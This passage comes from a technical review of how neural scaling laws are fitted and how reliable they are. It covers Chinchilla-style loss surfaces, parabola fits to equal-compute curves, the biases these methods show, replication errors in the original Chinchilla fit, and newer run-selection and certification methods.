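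These errors arise because the L leaves out the large models' long runs, so the fit infers their losses from the form of the law. If the true loss surface has an interaction that the law lacks, the fit compensates by distorting the law's constants. A narrow spread of ratios cannot explain the errors, because the smallest model in SK-Grid trained on 316 million to 316 billion tokens, a thousandfold range. On SK-Grid, moving from the full grid to the L raised the Chinchilla law's α from 0.34 to 0.52 and its irreducible loss from 1.75 to 2.16. The coefficient A rose from about 500 to 10,000, the highest value the fitting program allowed.

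Results on computer code support this explanation. Videau and colleagues found that model size and data interact only weakly on code, and the two laws were about equally suited to the L-shaped grid. Switching to that grid raised the Chinchilla law's error within the grid's range from 0.28% to 0.59%, and the coupled law's from 0.24% to 0.45%. A team cannot know in advance how strong the interaction will be in its own data, so adding a few long runs of moderately large models to the L would be a wise check on whichever law it uses.

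### Choosing each run from the results so far

All these layouts are fixed before training begins. A team could instead refit the law after each run and use the result to choose the next one. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, SL². It needs a list of possible runs with their costs, and a target region of expensive runs whose losses the team wants to predict.

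SL² starts with the runs that need the least compute, using 2.5 runs for each constant in the law, and then fits the law from 64 different starting guesses. Several different sets of constants may fit well, so SL² keeps all of them, along with an estimate of the uncertainty around each. For every remaining run, it estimates how much the result would reduce the uncertainty of predictions in the target region, which includes both the uncertainty within each fit and the disagreement between fits. SL² divides this expected reduction by the run's compute to the power 0.4, picks the run with the highest score, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

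Li and colleagues tested SL² on eight collections of completed experiments, with 65 laws in all. Most of these laws concern other choices, such as the learning rate or the training data mix. Only the task based on Farseer predicts loss from N and D alone, using a law with nine constants. The next table gives R² for its seven large target runs. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than predicting the average loss every time.

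| Method of choosing runs | 1% of the full compute | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Cheapest first | −0.89 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Most informative about the constants | −0.11 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Most informative about the target, using one fit | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| SL² | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Fitting the law to every run gave 0.91, so a tenth of the compute was enough to match that result. Most of the gain came from choosing runs with the target region in mind, and an older statistical method does this almost as well. Considering several fits at once made little difference on Farseer but helped more on some of the other tasks.

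SL² is not designed to determine A and B themselves, so it does not favor runs that would distinguish between sets of constants that predict the same losses in the target region. A team that wants to know the best ratio of tokens to parameters would therefore need to include runs at widely different ratios among its targets. Li and colleagues also warn that the method is less reliable when the assumed scaling law has the wrong form, and that it chooses each run without accounting for later ones.

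*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the compute used to tune hyperparameters. Many studies try dozens of learning rates and batch sizes for each pair of N and D, and keep only the best result. Jha and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to the runs completed so far, which predicts the loss for every untried combination of N, D, learning rate and batch size, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They start with small runs, and each new run may use only slightly more compute than the largest run so far. They then fit the scaling law to the measured and predicted losses together.

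They replayed this procedure on five existing collections of training runs. The main one is a grid of 909 runs covering 6 model sizes and 9 token budgets. For a law that relates loss to compute alone, the procedure recovered the full grid's constants with 1% to 10% of the compute. The procedure's forecasts for budgets of 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ operations differed from those of the full fit by an average of 1.1% to 1.6% when it used 1% of the grid's compute, and 0.2% to 0.4% when it used 5%.

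The evidence for the Chinchilla law is weaker. Jha and colleagues found that the restricted search recovered α, β and E sooner on most collections, but they do not report an overall saving or results for A and B. On StepLaw, a collection with only 17 combinations of N and D, the method found few of the best runs until it had used nearly the whole grid. They also measure success by agreement with a fit to the full grid, which may itself be poorly determined. In one of the five collections, from Porian and colleagues' study, the runs have similar ratios of tokens to parameters. Jha and colleagues describe that collection as unsuitable for fitting the Chinchilla law, so matching its full-grid fit with fewer runs would reproduce the same weakness.

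Some methods save compute in a way that makes A and B harder to recover. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) directs a fixed budget towards models that are likely to achieve the lowest loss for their compute, and cuts back on the rest. This is sensible for forecasting the best loss at a given budget, but it cuts back on the runs that could separate the two terms, because A and B are exactly interchangeable along compute-optimal runs.

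Forecasting loss and measuring the coefficients can also require different model sizes. Lourie and colleagues worked out how to divide a compute budget between scales when each scale needs several attempts to find good training settings. Their example has four scales, with each run using four times as much compute as a run at the scale below, and the goal is to predict the loss one step beyond the largest. The best plan is to do many runs at the small scales, using little of the compute, and to use most of it for a few runs at the largest scale. However, small models trained at very different ratios provide most of the information for separating A from B.

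### Do checkpoints count as extra runs?

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A model that trains on 400 tokens per parameter passes through every lower ratio, so the checkpoints from that one run seem to provide a range of token budgets. Even a study that trains every model to the same final ratio may have checkpoints at many lower ones. For example, DataDecide's models finish at about 100 tokens per parameter, but its published checkpoints start at 2.2.

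These checkpoints are usable if the learning rate stays constant after the warm-up. A checkpoint at 10 billion tokens is then the same model that a separate run of 10 billion tokens would have produced with the same settings and data order. In most runs, though, the learning rate decays, and a checkpoint from the middle has a higher loss than a run whose decay ended at that point, as in Kaplan and colleagues' runs that stopped early.

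This error would make the fit overstate the benefit of data and recommend too many tokens per parameter. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, going from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters by 0.103. If the high learning rate added 0.03 to the loss of the checkpoint at 10 billion tokens, the second 10 billion tokens would appear to lower the loss by 0.133, or 29% more than they really do.

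A team can avoid the error by keeping the learning rate constant in one long run and starting a short decay phase from each of several checkpoints, as MiniCPM did. Suppose a team wants results at five token budgets, each twice the last, and the decay phase takes the final tenth of each. Separate runs would use 1.94 times the compute of the longest run alone, while branching would use 1.09 times. This saves about 44%, which is useful but much less than the number of extra data points suggests, because the shorter runs use little compute anyway.

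Checkpoints from one run are also not independent measurements. They share the same initial weights and order of training text, so a lucky start can lower the loss at all of them, which looks like an effect of model size in the fit. Twelve checkpoints from one model therefore constrain A less than single runs of twelve different models. Kricheli and colleagues show that these correlated errors do not remove the difficulty of a single ray either, since the uncertainty of A still grows as the exponents approach each other, at the same rate as with independent errors.

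When Kricheli and colleagues added five collections of checkpoints to the five collections of fully trained models in their analysis of public data, the estimated effect of a wider spread fell from 40% to 4%, with an interval from −10% to 21%. The drop was largely due to one collection, which included checkpoints from as early as 0.00026 tokens per parameter, when a model with 1 billion parameters would have read only 260,000 tokens. Without that collection, the effect was 28%, with an interval of 16% to 41%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive, but there is little reason to expect a law for trained models to hold in the first moments of training.

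## How accurate is reading the best model size off equal-compute curves?

A developer who only wants the best split of a compute budget doesn't need to estimate A and B. Developers usually train several model sizes at each of a few budgets, find the size with the lowest loss at each one, and extend the trend to the budget of the large run. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced this parabola method as Approach 2 of the Chinchilla study. Czech and colleagues say it is probably the most widely adopted of the study's three methods, and list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon and Waymo among its users.

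### From loss curves to an allocation

At a fixed budget C, the team trains models of several sizes and gives each one D = C/(6N) tokens. It then fits a parabola to the losses:

L = p(log N)² + q log N + r

The lowest point of the parabola, at log N = −q/(2p), is the estimate of the best size N*. After estimating N* at several compute budgets C, the team fits a straight line to log N* against log C. The slope of the line is the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a, and the intercept is the log of the constant of proportionality.

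For example, at a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give losses of 2.548, 2.530 and 2.556 for models with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters. A parabola through these points has its minimum at 0.94 billion parameters, which agrees with the exact optimum. If the smallest model's loss were 0.01 too high, the estimated optimum would rise by 8%.

The three models have 80, 20 and 5 tokens per parameter. Models of different sizes trained with equal compute always differ in this ratio, so they cannot all fall on one ray, along which the ratio is constant.

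The method also needs no search from a grid of starting guesses, and anyone can check on a chart whether a curve has a clear minimum. Fitting a curve smooths out the gaps between the sizes tested. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that generate text by refining a noisy sequence, compared fitted minima with the best observed runs. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' way of counting compute, a power law for the best number of tokens had an R² of about 0.9 for the observed runs and about 0.99 for the fitted minima. However, a high R² only shows that the minima lie close to a line, and it would be the same if every estimate were 20% too high.

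The line gives only a slope and an intercept, but the Chinchilla law has five constants. The slope equals β/(α+β), so it determines the ratio of the exponents but not their individual values. The intercept determines G, a single combination of A, B and the exponents. Multiplying both A and B by ten, or changing E, would leave every minimum at the same model size.

The standard method uses only the positions of the curves' minima, but their heights are also informative because they fall towards E as compute grows. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) used both. With the exponent of compute fixed at 1/6, it estimated that the lowest achievable loss levels off at 1.52.

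Teams that want both the allocation and the full law sometimes train separate runs for each. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, an architecture whose compute grows linearly with context length, in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They fitted the loss surface to runs at seven ratios between 22 and 2,200 tokens per parameter, and fitted parabolas to separate equal-compute runs. The parabolas showed that the best xLSTM model is larger than the best transformer at the same compute budget. A bias that affected both architectures equally would cancel out in that comparison, but it would still distort a forecast of the best size for either one.

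### Lopsided curves

Czech and colleagues tested the method on noise-free losses calculated from scaling laws with known constants. They used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations, with 15 model sizes at each, and extrapolated the result to 10²⁴. When the exponents for parameters and tokens were both 0.31 and the model sizes were centred on the true optimum, the method recovered the best allocation almost perfectly. When the exponents differed, it gave the wrong number of tokens.

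The error arises because an equal-compute curve is a sum of two exponentials in log N, one falling and one rising. If α is larger than β, the loss rises more steeply towards small models than towards large ones. A parabola is symmetric, so the minimum of the best-fitting parabola is slightly off the true optimum.

A Taylor expansion gives the size of the shift. Let x = ln(N/N*). Near the optimum, the reducible loss is its minimum value multiplied by approximately

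1 + (αβ/2) × [x² + (β−α)x³/3]

A parabola can match the x² term but not the x³ term, which is zero only if the exponents are equal. Relative to x², the x³ term grows in proportion to x, so it matters more for models far from the optimum. Least squares absorbs part of it as a tilt, and the tilt moves the minimum. With 15 sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from N*/w to wN*, the fitted minimum is at approximately

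x = 0.114 (α−β)(ln w)²

The shift grows with the square of the sampling width on the logarithmic axis and does not depend on the budget, A, B or E. If a team samples the same relative range at every budget, all its estimates of N* are therefore wrong by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, this moves the line of N* against compute up or down without changing its slope, so the exponent is correct but the intercept is wrong.

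The table shows how far the predicted number of tokens was from the true optimum at 10²⁴ operations. A range of ±8× means model sizes from one eighth to eight times the optimum.

| Range of sizes | Chinchilla surface (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) | Strongly lopsided surface (α = 0.465, β = 0.155) |
|---|---|---|
| ±2× | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| ±4× | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| ±8× | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| ±16× | −5.1% | −23.1% |

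Czech and colleagues consider ±4× and ±8× typical of real experiments. On the Chinchilla surface, the ±8× range gives 3.92 trillion tokens instead of 4.04 trillion.

The lopsided surface is an extreme case. At 10²⁴ operations, its true optimum is a model with under 4 million parameters trained on 45 quadrillion tokens, which is impractical. The percentage error is still informative because it depends only on the exponents and the sampling. But exponents that differ by a factor of three are rare for text. In the published estimates that Czech and colleagues collected, β/α for language models is mostly between 0.8 and 1.4. The main exception is Kaplan and colleagues' 2.7, which was largely an artefact of their training setup. One family of protein models has a ratio of 3.4. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, where β is slightly larger than α, the formula gives an error of about 1% in the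 opposite direction for a ±8× range.

Other ways of locating the minimum don't assume the curve is symmetric. Porian and colleagues drew a smooth interpolating curve through the measured losses, repeated this many times with random noise added, and took the median position of the minimum. They used the spread of the positions to estimate the uncertainty for each budget. *Neural Scaling Universality* replaced the parabola with a formula designed for equal-compute curves. Using 323 runs grouped into 18 narrow ranges of compute, it obtained an exponent of 0.52 for model size.

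### Sampling around the wrong size

Those simulations centred the model sizes on the true optimum, which a real team doesn't know in advance. Czech and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the sampling centred on three times the optimal number of tokens at every budget. In another version, the centre started at the optimum for the smallest budget and drifted to three times the optimum for the largest.

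The next table gives the resulting errors in the predicted number of tokens, again at 10²⁴ operations.

| Surface | Sampling centre | ±2× | ±8× | ±16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exponents | Always 3× too high | +4.0% | +2.6% | +1.5% |
| Equal exponents | Drifts to 3× | +6.1% | +3.7% | +1.7% |
| Chinchilla | Always 3× too high | +7.1% | +3.4% | +0.2% |
| Chinchilla | Drifts to 3× | +11.6% | +6.9% | +3.1% |
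| Strongly lopsided | Always 3× too high | +19.2% | +7.0% | −2.4% |
| Strongly lopsided | Drifts to 3× | +34.6% | +23.0% | +14.0% |

Fitting a parabola corrects most of the error from centring the sampled model sizes on the wrong value. If the parameter and token exponents are equal, a centre that is 200% too high leads to an estimate at most 4% too high. A parabola fitted over a narrow range matches the slope and curvature of the loss curve at the centre, and its minimum is the estimate. This estimate is slightly off because the curvature changes between the centre and the true minimum. Sampling a wider range helps because it includes runs near the true minimum or beyond it.

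A constant offset shifts every estimate by the same factor, so it affects only the intercept, just as lopsidedness does. If the offset grows with the budget, the slope changes too. For the Chinchilla surface with ±2× sampling, the growing offset raises the exponent for tokens from 0.548 to about 0.556, and the error grows by nearly two percentage points with each further tenfold increase in compute. On the lopsided surface, the exponent rises from 0.75 to about 0.77, which accounts for most of the 34.6% error.

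The two biases can also cancel each other. In these tests, lopsidedness alone leads to too few tokens, and a centre placed too high leads to too many. That is why the error on the Chinchilla surface nearly vanishes with a constant offset and a ±16× range. A team could not count on this coincidence. The direction of the offset also matters. By the same calculation, centring narrow samples on a third of the optimal tokens, instead of three times the optimum, would cause an error of less than 1% on the Chinchilla surface.

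Czech and colleagues found signs of these problems in the curves published by Hoffmann and colleagues, Meta and DeepSeek. At some budgets most of the runs lie on one side of the minimum, and the imbalance varies between budgets. Even an off-centre fit usually shows roughly where the minimum is, so a team can reduce the error by adding a few runs on the sparser side.

### Random error

Sampling a narrower range of model sizes reduces the lopsidedness bias but makes the minimum harder to locate when the losses are noisy. Suppose a team trains 15 models at 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and each loss has a typical random error of 0.01. On the Chinchilla surface, the standard error of N* is about 2.5% with ±8× sampling and 7.5% with ±2×. For a single curve, the wider range is the better choice, even though its bias is 2.9% instead of 0.3%. With many budgets, the random errors partly average out, but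 the bias remains.

Czech and colleagues compared the random error of the parabola method with that of the surface fit. To eliminate the parabola method's bias, they used equal exponents and perfectly centred sampling, then added noise of 0.01 to 0.05 to the losses. The parabola method's estimate of the exponent had about eight times the variance of the surface fit's (nearly three times the standard error), so it would need roughly eight times as many runs to be as precise.

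The difference comes from how many numbers each method has to estimate. The parabola method fits three numbers at every budget and two more for the final line, which makes 29 for the nine budgets in the Chinchilla study. The surface method fits five, because it assumes one law governs all the curves. A run at one budget therefore helps determine the minimum at every other budget.

This assumption was true in the simulation because Czech and colleagues generated the losses from the same law they fitted. If real losses follow a different law, pooling the budgets can introduce its own bias.

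They also ran a harsher test on the lopsided surface, with a drifting centre, noise of 0.05 to 0.2 and as few as two budgets with four runs each. Among 9,216 fits, the worst error in the exponent for model size was 716% with the parabola method and 44% with the surface fit as Hoffmann and colleagues set it up. The true exponent was only 0.25, which inflates the percentages, and most of the noise levels were well above those in real experiments. The result mainly shows that fitting parabolas to a few noisy runs can be very inaccurate.

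Systematic error can be larger than random error. Bruwel, Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations*, trained models to produce descriptions of three-dimensional shapes built from tetrahedra. From equal-compute curves, they obtained an exponent of 0.49 for model size, with a statistical interval of 0.48 to 0.50. They also allowed ±0.02 for systematic error, twice the statistical margin.

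### When a 3% error in tokens is harmless

Because the minimum is flat, a small error in the allocation wastes very little compute. If N is off by a factor of e^x at a fixed budget, matching the optimal loss takes extra compute of approximately

(α+β)/2 × x²

as a share of the budget. The next table applies this to errors from the simulations. The exponents add up to 0.62 on both surfaces.

| Error in tokens | Source of the error | Extra compute |
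|---|---|---|
| 2.9% too few | Chinchilla surface, ±8×, centred | 0.03% |
| 11.6% too many | Chinchilla surface, ±2×, drifting | 0.4% |
| 23.1% too few | Lopsided surface, ±16×, centred | 2.1% |
| 34.6% too many | Lopsided surface, ±2×, drifting | 2.7% |

A 3% error in tokens is harmless for choosing the size of a single model. The 0.03% of compute it wastes is worth about $6,000 on a budget the size of Llama 3's, at the prices Czech and colleagues assume. Rounding the model to a convenient number of layers could easily cost more. Much larger errors are tolerable too. According to a calculation on the blog Educating Silicon, which uses the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model 25% smaller than optimal needs only 3% more compute to reach the same loss.

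A 3% error is more serious if it comes from a drift in the centre of the sampled model sizes, because it will be larger at the final run's budget. Such an error also matters more when a team wants to know whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls with compute. With equal exponents and narrow sampling, a centre that drifts to three times the optimum makes a constant ratio appear to rise by 2% per tenfold increase in compute.

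These errors can waste more compute when the training data isn't only text. Czech and colleagues simulated sampling model sizes within a factor of two of a center that drifted to three times the optimum, then extrapolated to Llama 3's compute budget. With constants fitted to Meta's runs, where the exponents α and β are almost equal, the misallocation wasted 0.2% of the budget. It wasted 8.0% for SODA, a model of audio and text whose β is 1.56 times its α, and 10.1% for a multimodal model with a ratio of 1.91.

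The 0.2% is far below the 6.5% waste that Czech and colleagues estimated from Meta's actual pilot runs, so lopsidedness and a smooth drift of this size explain little of it. Nearly all of the 6.5% disappeared when they removed runs far to one side of a minimum and whole budgets whose curves were too flat to show a clear minimum. The same filters reduced the estimated waste on the Chinchilla data from 37.9% to 12.5%. These figures assume the surface fit is correct, so part of the remaining disagreement could come from an error in that fit.

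## How reliable is fitting the whole loss surface at once?

A surface fit of all five constants predicts the loss for any number of parameters N and tokens D, so developers can use it to plan overtrained models as well as to find the best model size for a budget. Czech and colleagues judged the parabola method against this kind of fit. The search for the constants can stop at the wrong values, however, as it did in the Chinchilla paper. Even a successful search returns only one set of constants, and very different sets may fit the runs almost as well.

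### The original procedure

Hoffmann and colleagues searched over the logarithms of A, B and E instead of the constants themselves. With a = log A, b = log B and e = log E, the predicted log loss is

log L = log[exp(a − α log N) + exp(b − β log D) + exp(e)]

This keeps A, B and E positive and brings the five unknowns closer in size. For example, B = 2,085 becomes b = 7.6.

For each run, let z be the difference between the predicted and the measured log loss. The search minimises the total of a Huber function of z:

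Huber(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001. With a larger δ, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted held-out larger runs poorly, while a smaller δ made no difference. At a loss of 2.5, a δ of 0.001 means the penalty grows with the square of the error only up to an error of 0.0025. Czech and colleagues found typical errors of 0.01 to 0.05 in real equal-compute experiments, so for most runs the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the error.

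The search used L-BFGS, a standard method that moves downhill using the slope of the objective and an estimate of its curvature. Hoffmann and colleagues started it from 4,500 points, with exponents from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5, e from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and a and b from 0 to 25 in steps of 5. They kept the end point with the lowest objective. The best starting point was not at the edge of this grid, which suggests the grid was wide enough but doesn't show that each search finished.

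The surface fit recommended smaller models mainly because of a fault in the search for the best-fitting coefficients. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the smaller models to curvature in the relation between compute and the best model size. In their account, small-budget runs fitted the law less well, so the Huber function gave them less influence, and the large-budget runs favoured smaller models.

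### The replication

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs from a chart in the paper. They read each run's loss from the colour of its point, which was one of 256 shades. Five of the recovered runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. The law did not fit these five, and the main refit excludes them. The table gives the constants with their standard errors.

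| Constant | Original | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406.4 | 482 ± 125 | 463 ± 145 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 ± 1,293 | 12,530 ± 61,650 |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 ± 0.03 | 1.89 ± 0.04 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 ± 0.02 | 0.345 ± 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 ± 0.02 | 0.452 ± 0.05 |

The differences in E and β between the original fit and the main refit are far too large to be due to chance. B differs by a factor of five, but the difference is not statistically significant because the estimate of B is so uncertain.

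The published law fit badly for two separate reasons, the larger of which was rounding. The paper prints β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data term at 100 billion tokens by about 13%, or 0.04 in loss. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log-likelihood, which measures how probable each set of constants makes the observed losses. It was 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the precise ones and 880 for the refit. Rounding therefore accounts for 87% of the gap between the published constants and the refit, but the remaining 42 units are still decisive evidence against the precise constants.

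The other fault was that the search stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber values over runs instead of summing them. With δ at 0.001, a run whose predicted loss is off by 0.4% contributes only 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the average is a few millionths. L-BFGS programs typically stop when the improvement per step, or the slope, falls below a fixed tolerance. Averaging over 400 runs makes both quantities 400 times smaller than summing would, so the search can stop while the constants are still far from their best values.

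Early stopping also made one of the original confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of compute in the formula for the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues, using about 240 runs, obtained an interval about 50 times wider. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, the original interval would have required about 240 × 50², or 600,000 runs. Each time Hoffmann and colleagues refit the formula to a random sample of the data, the search stopped after barely moving the constants. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original paper's lead authors, confirmed this cause after the first version of the replication appeared.

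Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked the interval using a different chart in the Chinchilla paper. That chart plots loss on an axis, and its file stores the coordinates of every marker, so they could read the values without relying on colours. They decoded 115 runs and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide, over forty times the reported width, with a central estimate near 0.50. This rules out imprecise colour readings as the reason for the wider interval, though it is not an independent experiment because the runs are from the same study.

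Sun and Xiao could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every refit from the constants already fitted to the full data, a common shortcut to save time. The shortcut should do no harm if each refit runs to completion, but combined with a loose stopping rule it can make the interval too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the grid of starting points in their refits, but they used a search method that converged reliably, and their interval was wide.

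The errors mattered most for models far from the compute-optimal ratio. For a model with 8 billion parameters, increasing the training data from 20 to 1,875 tokens per parameter lowers the predicted loss by 0.19 under the original constants but by 0.13 under the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues list several later works that relied on the original constants, including some of their own group's research and a study by Sardana and colleagues of when to overtrain a model to save inference compute.

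### Why a wide spread of ratios did not make B precise

Hoffmann and colleagues' runs cover a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios and easily pass Kricheli and colleagues' coverage test, but that test assumes the exponents are known. Because β is uncertain, B is uncertain by more than half its value. Raising β by one standard error, 0.02, makes B about 1.7 times larger if the data term at 100 billion tokens stays the same.

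Writing the law with D in units of 100 billion tokens would remove much of this uncertainty, because the coefficient would then equal the data term at 100 billion tokens, which the runs determine much better. The uncertainty in β would still matter for extrapolation. If the data term is held fixed at 100 billion tokens, changing β by 0.02 changes the term at 10 trillion tokens by about 10%.

The choice of runs can matter more. When the constants are fitted to all 245 runs, the formulas for the optimum give about 6 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's training budget, compared with 18 for the main refit. (Besiroglu and colleagues give 25.6 as the best ratio for the larger set, without stating a budget.) Excluding five runs, 2% of the data, triples the recommended ratio. There is a good reason to exclude them, since no developer would train a model on so few tokens, but the standard errors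 of the main refit do not account for that decision.

Some researchers reduce the uncertainty by fixing the exponents in advance. *Neural Scaling Universality* assumes that loss falls with the number of tokens to the power 1/3, and splits the model term into separate terms for width and depth. As a check, it left the exponents free when fitting 235 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and obtained a data exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01, close to the assumed value. But fixing the exponents doesn't guarantee a precise ratio. For Pythia, another family of models, fixing them gave a best ratio of 60 ± 38 tokens per parameter.

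### Searching over two constants instead of five

The surface fit has a reputation for being unstable, but part of the difficulty is avoidable. If α and β are fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary regression gives their best values directly. Czech and colleagues use this in a method called variable projection.

For example, take the exponents 0.3478 and 0.3658 and three losses from the refitted law:

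| Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 2.454 |
| 1 billion | 40 billion | 2.450 |

Doubling the parameters lowers N^(−α) by 0.0001587 and the loss by 0.076, so A is 0.076/0.0001587, or 479. Doubling the tokens lowers D^(−β) by 0.0000382 and the loss by 0.080, so B is 2,094. Subtracting both terms from the first loss leaves 1.818 for E. All three are close to the true constants, and the small differences come from rounding the losses.

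If both exponents were 0.30, the same steps would give A = 203, B = 525 and E = 1.70, which would also fit the three losses exactly. We need more runs, over a wider range of scales, to choose between the two pairs of exponents. With more than three runs, the regression usually can't match every loss, so each pair of exponents has a minimum sum of squared errors. Variable projection searches for the pair with the lowest minimum, first on a coarse grid and then locally.

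Czech and colleagues measured how much easier this makes the search, using noise-free losses from their strongly lopsided surface. The condition number of the objective's curvature was about 3.5 × 10¹¹ when they searched over all five constants and about 11 when they searched over only α and β. In the five-constant search, the objective was flattest in the directions of A and B and steepest in those of the exponents, so a program can make good progress on the exponents and meet its stopping rule while A and B are still unresolved.

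When the losses had no noise, careful searches over either two or five constants recovered the true values almost exactly. The methods differed more when the losses were noisy and the centre drifted. The next table gives each method's worst error in the exponent for model size.

| Method | Worst error |
|---|---|
| Parabola method | 716% |
| Surface fit from one random start, without logarithms | 296% |
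| Surface fit from a grid of starts, without logarithms | 74% |
| Surface fit with Hoffmann and colleagues' settings | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

A grid of starting points and the use of logarithms prevented most of the worst failures. In a typical case, variable projection was about as accurate as the surface fits that used a grid, so its main advantage over a carefully run five-constant search is simplicity. Videau and colleagues found that the search method L-BFGS needed careful tuning, while CMA-ES, which evolves a population of candidate solutions, reached the same fits without it.

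None of this adds information about the constants, so although the drop from 3.5 × 10¹¹ to 11 means the search is easier, the estimates are no more precise. In the usual approximation near the best fit, α and β have the same standard errors whether the program searches over two constants or five, and getting A and B by regression leaves them as uncertain as searching for them directly. If the runs all lie on one ray, A and B remain as hard to separate as before.

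Variable projection also limits the choice of objective. It works with squared errors in the loss, but not with the Huber function applied to errors in the logarithm of the loss, because the logarithm of the law is not linear in E, A and B. Czech and colleagues argue that squared error is appropriate when the noise is the same size at every budget, and found no strong evidence against this in most of the real experiments they examined. Mlodozeniec and Frei have seen lower extrapolation errors when fitting the logarithm of the loss, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

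The fitting objective can noticeably change the constants. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 runs from the Chinchilla data in several ways. The last column below comes from applying the formulas for the optimum to their constants at Chinchilla's compute budget.

| Objective | E | α | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in loss | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6 |
| Squared error in log loss | 1.893 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 8 |
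| Huber function | 1.827 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 7 |

E changes by 0.08, but the best ratio hardly changes. All three ratios are much closer to the 6 that Besiroglu and colleagues got by fitting all 245 runs than to the 18 they got in their main refit. For this dataset, the choice of runs affects the best ratio more than the choice of objective does.

### Proving that a fit is close to the best

A search from a grid of starting points returns the best fit it found but doesn't show how much better another fit could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei address this with branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of possible constants at a time.

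They first rewrite the law so that raising any of its five unknowns never lowers the predicted loss for any training run. For example, they replace A with the value of the model term for the smallest model in the data, and α with e^(−α). A box is a range of values for each unknown. Within a box, every run's predicted loss is lowest when all the unknowns are at their minimum and highest when they are all at their maximum.

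Suppose that for one run these two predictions are 2.40 and 2.50, and the measured loss is 2.53. Every set of constants in the box then mispredicts that run's loss by at least 0.03. Adding up the penalties for these minimum errors over all runs gives a lower bound on the objective anywhere in the box. If the bound is worse than the best fit found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. The guarantee covers only the initial range of constants, which is at least as wide as Hoffmann and colleagues' grid.

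Mlodozeniec and Frei used this method to check ordinary surface fits on four collections of real runs: 123 from the Chinchilla study, 133 from Llama 3, 81 from Delphi and 149 from models that Apple researchers trained on the DCLM dataset. Running L-BFGS from 3,125 (5⁵) starting points gave an objective 2% to 180% above the minimum. At 180%, the prediction errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.8 times as large as in the best fit, depending on how many exceed the Huber threshold. On the Llama 3 runs, a search from only 32 points found a better fit than the search from 3,125.

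These percentages depend on the settings of the search. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber values over runs and kept their program's default stopping rule, much as in the original Chinchilla fit, where such a combination spoiled the result. Summing the values or tightening the tolerance might remove much of the excess. The result shows that a common way of running the surface fit is unreliable, but other ways may miss the minimum by less.

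### How far equally good fits disagree

The same method can find the highest and lowest predictions at a chosen scale among all fits that are nearly as good as the best. The algorithm searches for the most extreme prediction instead of the lowest objective, and discards boxes that contain no near-best fit. The resulting range is called a prediction envelope.

For laws with three constants, computing each end of the range took less than a minute. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed one artificial example to be ambiguous by generating the losses of ten runs from two power laws joined in the middle. Two fits to these runs had nearly the same objective value, but at 300 times the largest training budget, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed 75-fold.

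Certifying a narrow tolerance takes much more computation with five constants. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the work by 2⁵, or 32. For the four real collections, Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore used an ordinary local method to search for extreme fits among those at least as good as the one from 3,125 starting points. They compared the fits' predictions for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter at 300 times the largest training budget. The extreme fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. A more thorough search could only widen these ranges.

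Such large factors can come from modest differences in loss, because the loss curve is nearly flat at that scale. For the Chinchilla runs, 300 times the largest budget is 9 × 10²³ operations. Under the refitted constants, using 14 times less compute than that would raise the loss by 0.09, or about 4%, and using 146 times less would raise it by 0.21.

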